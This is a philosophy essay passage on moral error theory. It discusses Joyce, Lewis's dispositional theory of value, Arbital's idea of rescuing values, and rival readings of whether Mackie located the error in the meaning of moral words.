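Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier showed that burning things combine with oxygen, and chemists concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. They didn't decide that "phlogiston" had been a name for oxygen, because burning things take in oxygen rather than giving it off.

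Physicists treated motion differently. Isaac Newton thought that a body's true motion was its motion through absolute space. Later physicists gave up absolute space, so they could say that a train was moving only relative to something else, such as the track. But they didn't conclude that trains never move. Motion relative to the track is enough to explain when a train arrives and how hard it hits the buffers.

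Richard Joyce thinks moral judgments, like claims about phlogiston, assume something that doesn't exist. In his view, people who call an act wrong mean that everyone has a reason not to do it, regardless of their desires, and a system of values that didn't imply such reasons wouldn't be morality. But Karl could have such a reason and ignore it. The fact that Karl is possible therefore doesn't show that there are no such reasons, and Joyce needs a separate argument for that claim.

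If morality loses only its supposed power to motivate everyone, it seems more like motion. Suppose Nora learns that someone like Karl could exist. She can still treat the hedgehogs' pain as a reason not to light the pile, teach her children not to burn animals, and distinguish cruelty from carelessness. She only has to stop expecting everyone who understands her to care.

The philosopher Mark Johnston, as Kalf (2018) explains in *Mackie's Conceptual Reform Moral Error Theory*, distinguishes the beliefs that guide people in applying a concept from the metaphysical pictures they associate with it. If a picture turns out to be false, people can often go on using the concept. Nobody decides whether an act is wrong by asking whether its wrongness would move every possible mind, so on Johnston's test universal motivation looks like part of the metaphysical picture of wrongness.

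### Lewis on what we would value

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Michael Smith and Johnston, David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it. If an addict desires a drug but wishes he didn't, he doesn't value it.

Conditions are ideal when a person has imagined the thing in question as fully as possible. To find out whether the safety of wild animals is a value, Nora would imagine the world with and without it, as vividly and thoroughly as she could, and then see whether she wanted to care about their safety.

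This connects values with motivation, but only conditionally. A person will pursue a value if he is one of "us", has imagined it fully, desires what he wants to desire, has no stronger conflicting desire, and acts sensibly on his desires. Karl may not be one of "us". In his own contribution, Smith said he was unsure whether a theory of rightness based on Lewis's theory would give him the kind of internalism he wanted.

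Lewis's theory also makes values depend on what we happen to be like. If we had been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze, it seems they would have been values, which is hard to accept. Lewis thought that, strictly speaking, Mackie may be right that there are no values, because nothing could satisfy everything we expect of a genuine value. But he thought we can also speak loosely and call whatever comes closest a value, in which case common sense is right that there are values.

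Lewis thought that the choice between speaking strictly and speaking loosely was largely a matter of temperament. One philosopher may say there are no values while another goes on talking about them, even if they agree about everything else. Kalf objects that if a concept refers only to objectively prescriptive properties and there are none, error theory follows whatever anyone's temperament. That is true, but Kalf also grants that ordinary moral talk supports a less demanding analysis. Kalf's objection doesn't answer Lewis's question about which analysis should decide whether values exist.

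It is also unclear who "we" are. Lewis left this flexible, so "we" might mean the speaker and a few people like her, or all of humanity. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, uses the term "nonconvergence" for the problem that candidate values may not produce the same response in all of us.

If "we" includes everyone and people's dispositions differ enough, there may be few values or none. Smith points out that a philosopher can accept a dispositional account of what a value would be and still be an error theorist. If "we" includes only people like Nora, there are probably more values, but Karl can reject them without being mistaken about what people like *him* would value. Neither choice refutes Lewis's theory, but the second leaves out some of what people want when they tell Karl he is wrong.

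### Arbital's rescue

Lewis left people free to speak strictly or loosely, but an Arbital article argues that people should by default keep their values when they learn that what they value is made of unexpected parts. The article calls this "rescuing the utility function". A utility function is a mathematical description of how much an agent wants each possible outcome.

Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and wanted the world to *be* warm as well as to feel warm. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining particles bumping into one another doesn't make anyone feel cosy, so a person might despair and say that there are only particles and no heat. Arbital's answer is that the bathwater is as warm as ever and that its warmth *is* the motion of its particles. People's feelings are attached to their old picture of heat, and they can learn to attach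 them to the new one. The idea that only heat without parts is worth having is a value judgment that physics doesn't support.

Arbital describes three agents who might face this discovery:

- A confused agent still has her old feelings about warmth but doesn't know how to fit them to a world of particles.
- An indifferent agent has no feelings about warmth and doesn't want any.
- A revised agent feels about moving particles as people used to feel about warmth.

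The confused agent wants to resolve her confusion, but she can't decide which of the other two to become just by wanting to be consistent. Both are already consistent, and neither wants to change. Arbital therefore appeals to what she finds attractive while she is still confused. Few people would choose to end up caring about nothing.

The argument is partly circular, as Arbital admits. It concludes that people *should* rescue their values, but "should" is one of the ideas that may need rescuing. Arbital replies that the position is at least self-consistent, because people who rescue their values will still approve of having done so. This is weak support, since the indifferent agent will approve of her choice too. The appeal to what people already care about is more persuasive. Nora cares about the hedgehogs, and discovering that Karl doesn't gives her no reason to stop.

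Arbital doesn't recommend rescuing every theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warmth good. If they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, but it would be more sensible to return to the feelings they had about warmth before they adopted the theory. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness was whatever God wants, and then lost her faith, could return to her earlier moral feelings instead of looking for a substitute for God.

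A universalist who changes her mind can do the same if universalism is a theory she added to her moral feelings, as Arbital's hunter-gatherer example is meant to show. Arbital adds that if people had grown up thinking of rightness as the result of a certain calculation, they would have found the idea natural and not at all disappointing.

However, people can be committed to something they have never put into words, just as they follow rules of grammar they couldn't state. Mackie thought the claim to objectivity was implicit in this way. How people describe an unmoved person is better evidence of their commitments than their lack of an explicit theory. Their answers about the egoistic Anna suggest that many don't treat universal motivation as part of what "wrong" means.

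The comparison with heat has another weakness. The motion of particles explains why ice melts and why heat flows from hot things to cold ones, so we have excellent evidence that heat consists of that motion. There is no comparable agreement about what rightness consists of. Arbital allows that some rescues will be less transparent than this one, but a rescue still needs something for people's moral feelings to attach to.

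### Whether a rescue changes the subject

We can save almost any word by giving it a new meaning. In Kalf's example, "witch" refers to women with supernatural powers, and there are none. We could decide that from tomorrow it will refer to marginalised women who wear black. There would then be witches, but this wouldn't show that past accusations of witchcraft were right.

Someone might say the same about a rescued "wrong". In *Reinventing Ethics*, Ridge (2020) describes an approach he calls conceptual pruning, which avoids this problem. Some gamblers think of luck as a property that makes a person likely to win the next hand too, but nobody has that property. People also call a player lucky if she did better than anyone could reasonably have predicted, and many players are lucky in that sense. We can drop the first use and keep the second without inventing a new meaning.

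Pruning works for "wrong" only if people already use the word without implying that wrongness must move everyone. Externalists think people do this all the time. If externalists are mistaken and every use carries this implication, rescuing the word requires changing its meaning at least slightly. Whether this also changes the subject depends on how much of the word's use survives. The new "witch" would no longer help anyone explain a failed harvest, but Nora could use a revised "wrong" to criticise nearly all the same acts for nearly all the same reasons.

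### Whether Mackie put the error in the meaning of moral words

Mackie's readers disagree about whether he thought that moral claims, as people now make them, could be true.

Berker thinks Mackie held that moral claims can be true, even though they carry the false assumption that values are objective. Mackie compared the case to colour. The conventional meaning of colour words may include the naive view that colours are in objects just as we see them. Berker argues that "This pen is blue" can still be true even if that view is false. Berker also points out that Mackie described his view as a reply to nihilism about value in *The Miracle of Theism*, which he finished just before he died.

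Ridge, who builds on work by Victor Moberger, thinks Mackie wanted to remove one part of moral language and keep the rest. Mackie analysed "good" as, roughly, "such as to satisfy requirements of the kind in question", and the requirements can come from a human institution. A speaker who calls an act wrong may therefore mean only that it breaks the rules of a moral practice she supports, and what she says can be true. Most speakers also imply that those rules are objectively valid, and Ridge thinks Mackie wanted them to drop this implication. In support, Ridge notes that Mackie usually attributes the error to "many" or "ordinary" moral judgments rather than to all.

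Kalf thinks Mackie wanted to replace our moral concepts because they require objective values. In a 1976 book, Mackie wrote that ethics needed "conceptual reform, rather than mere analysis of our present concepts". Kalf takes this to mean that we should keep our moral words but use them to refer to what serves people's desires and helps them cooperate. Ridge replies that people can reform morality without new concepts. If Mackie is right that patriotism has outlived its usefulness as a virtue, people can stop encouraging it, much as a parliament can change what is legal without changing the concept of law.

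Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, argues that Mackie didn't take a side. Lossau distinguishes a strong error theory, on which every moral statement necessarily involves the error, from a weak one, on which most do. Mackie accepted the strong theory in his first paper (1946). In 1977 he wrote only that it was not "going too far" to say that the assumption of objectivity belongs to the "basic, conventional meanings of moral terms".

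That passage is a problem for Berker. In an earlier book, Mackie defined the basic meaning of a sentence by how things must be for it to be true. If the false assumption is part of the basic meaning of "wrong", sentences that call acts wrong are presumably untrue. But "not going too far" is a cautious phrase, and Lossau reads it as sympathy for the strong theory rather than an endorsement. The weak theory is enough for Mackie's two aims, which were to show that an analysis of moral language is incomplete if it leaves out the claim to objectivity, and that we can't learn what values there are by studying how people talk.

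Lossau's reading seems the most plausible because it explains both the cautious wording and the passage about meaning. It also implies that even Mackie, whom philosophers often cite for the claim that nothing is right or wrong, didn't commit himself to the premise about meaning that this claim depends on.

Mackie thought people had good reason to keep some system of morality, because their sympathies are limited and they need shared rules to live together. He accepted that a psychopath with no sympathy or moral feeling "simply stands outside the system of control". Karl may stand outside it too, but Nora and her neighbours can still have a rule against burning hedgehogs and stop him from breaking it.
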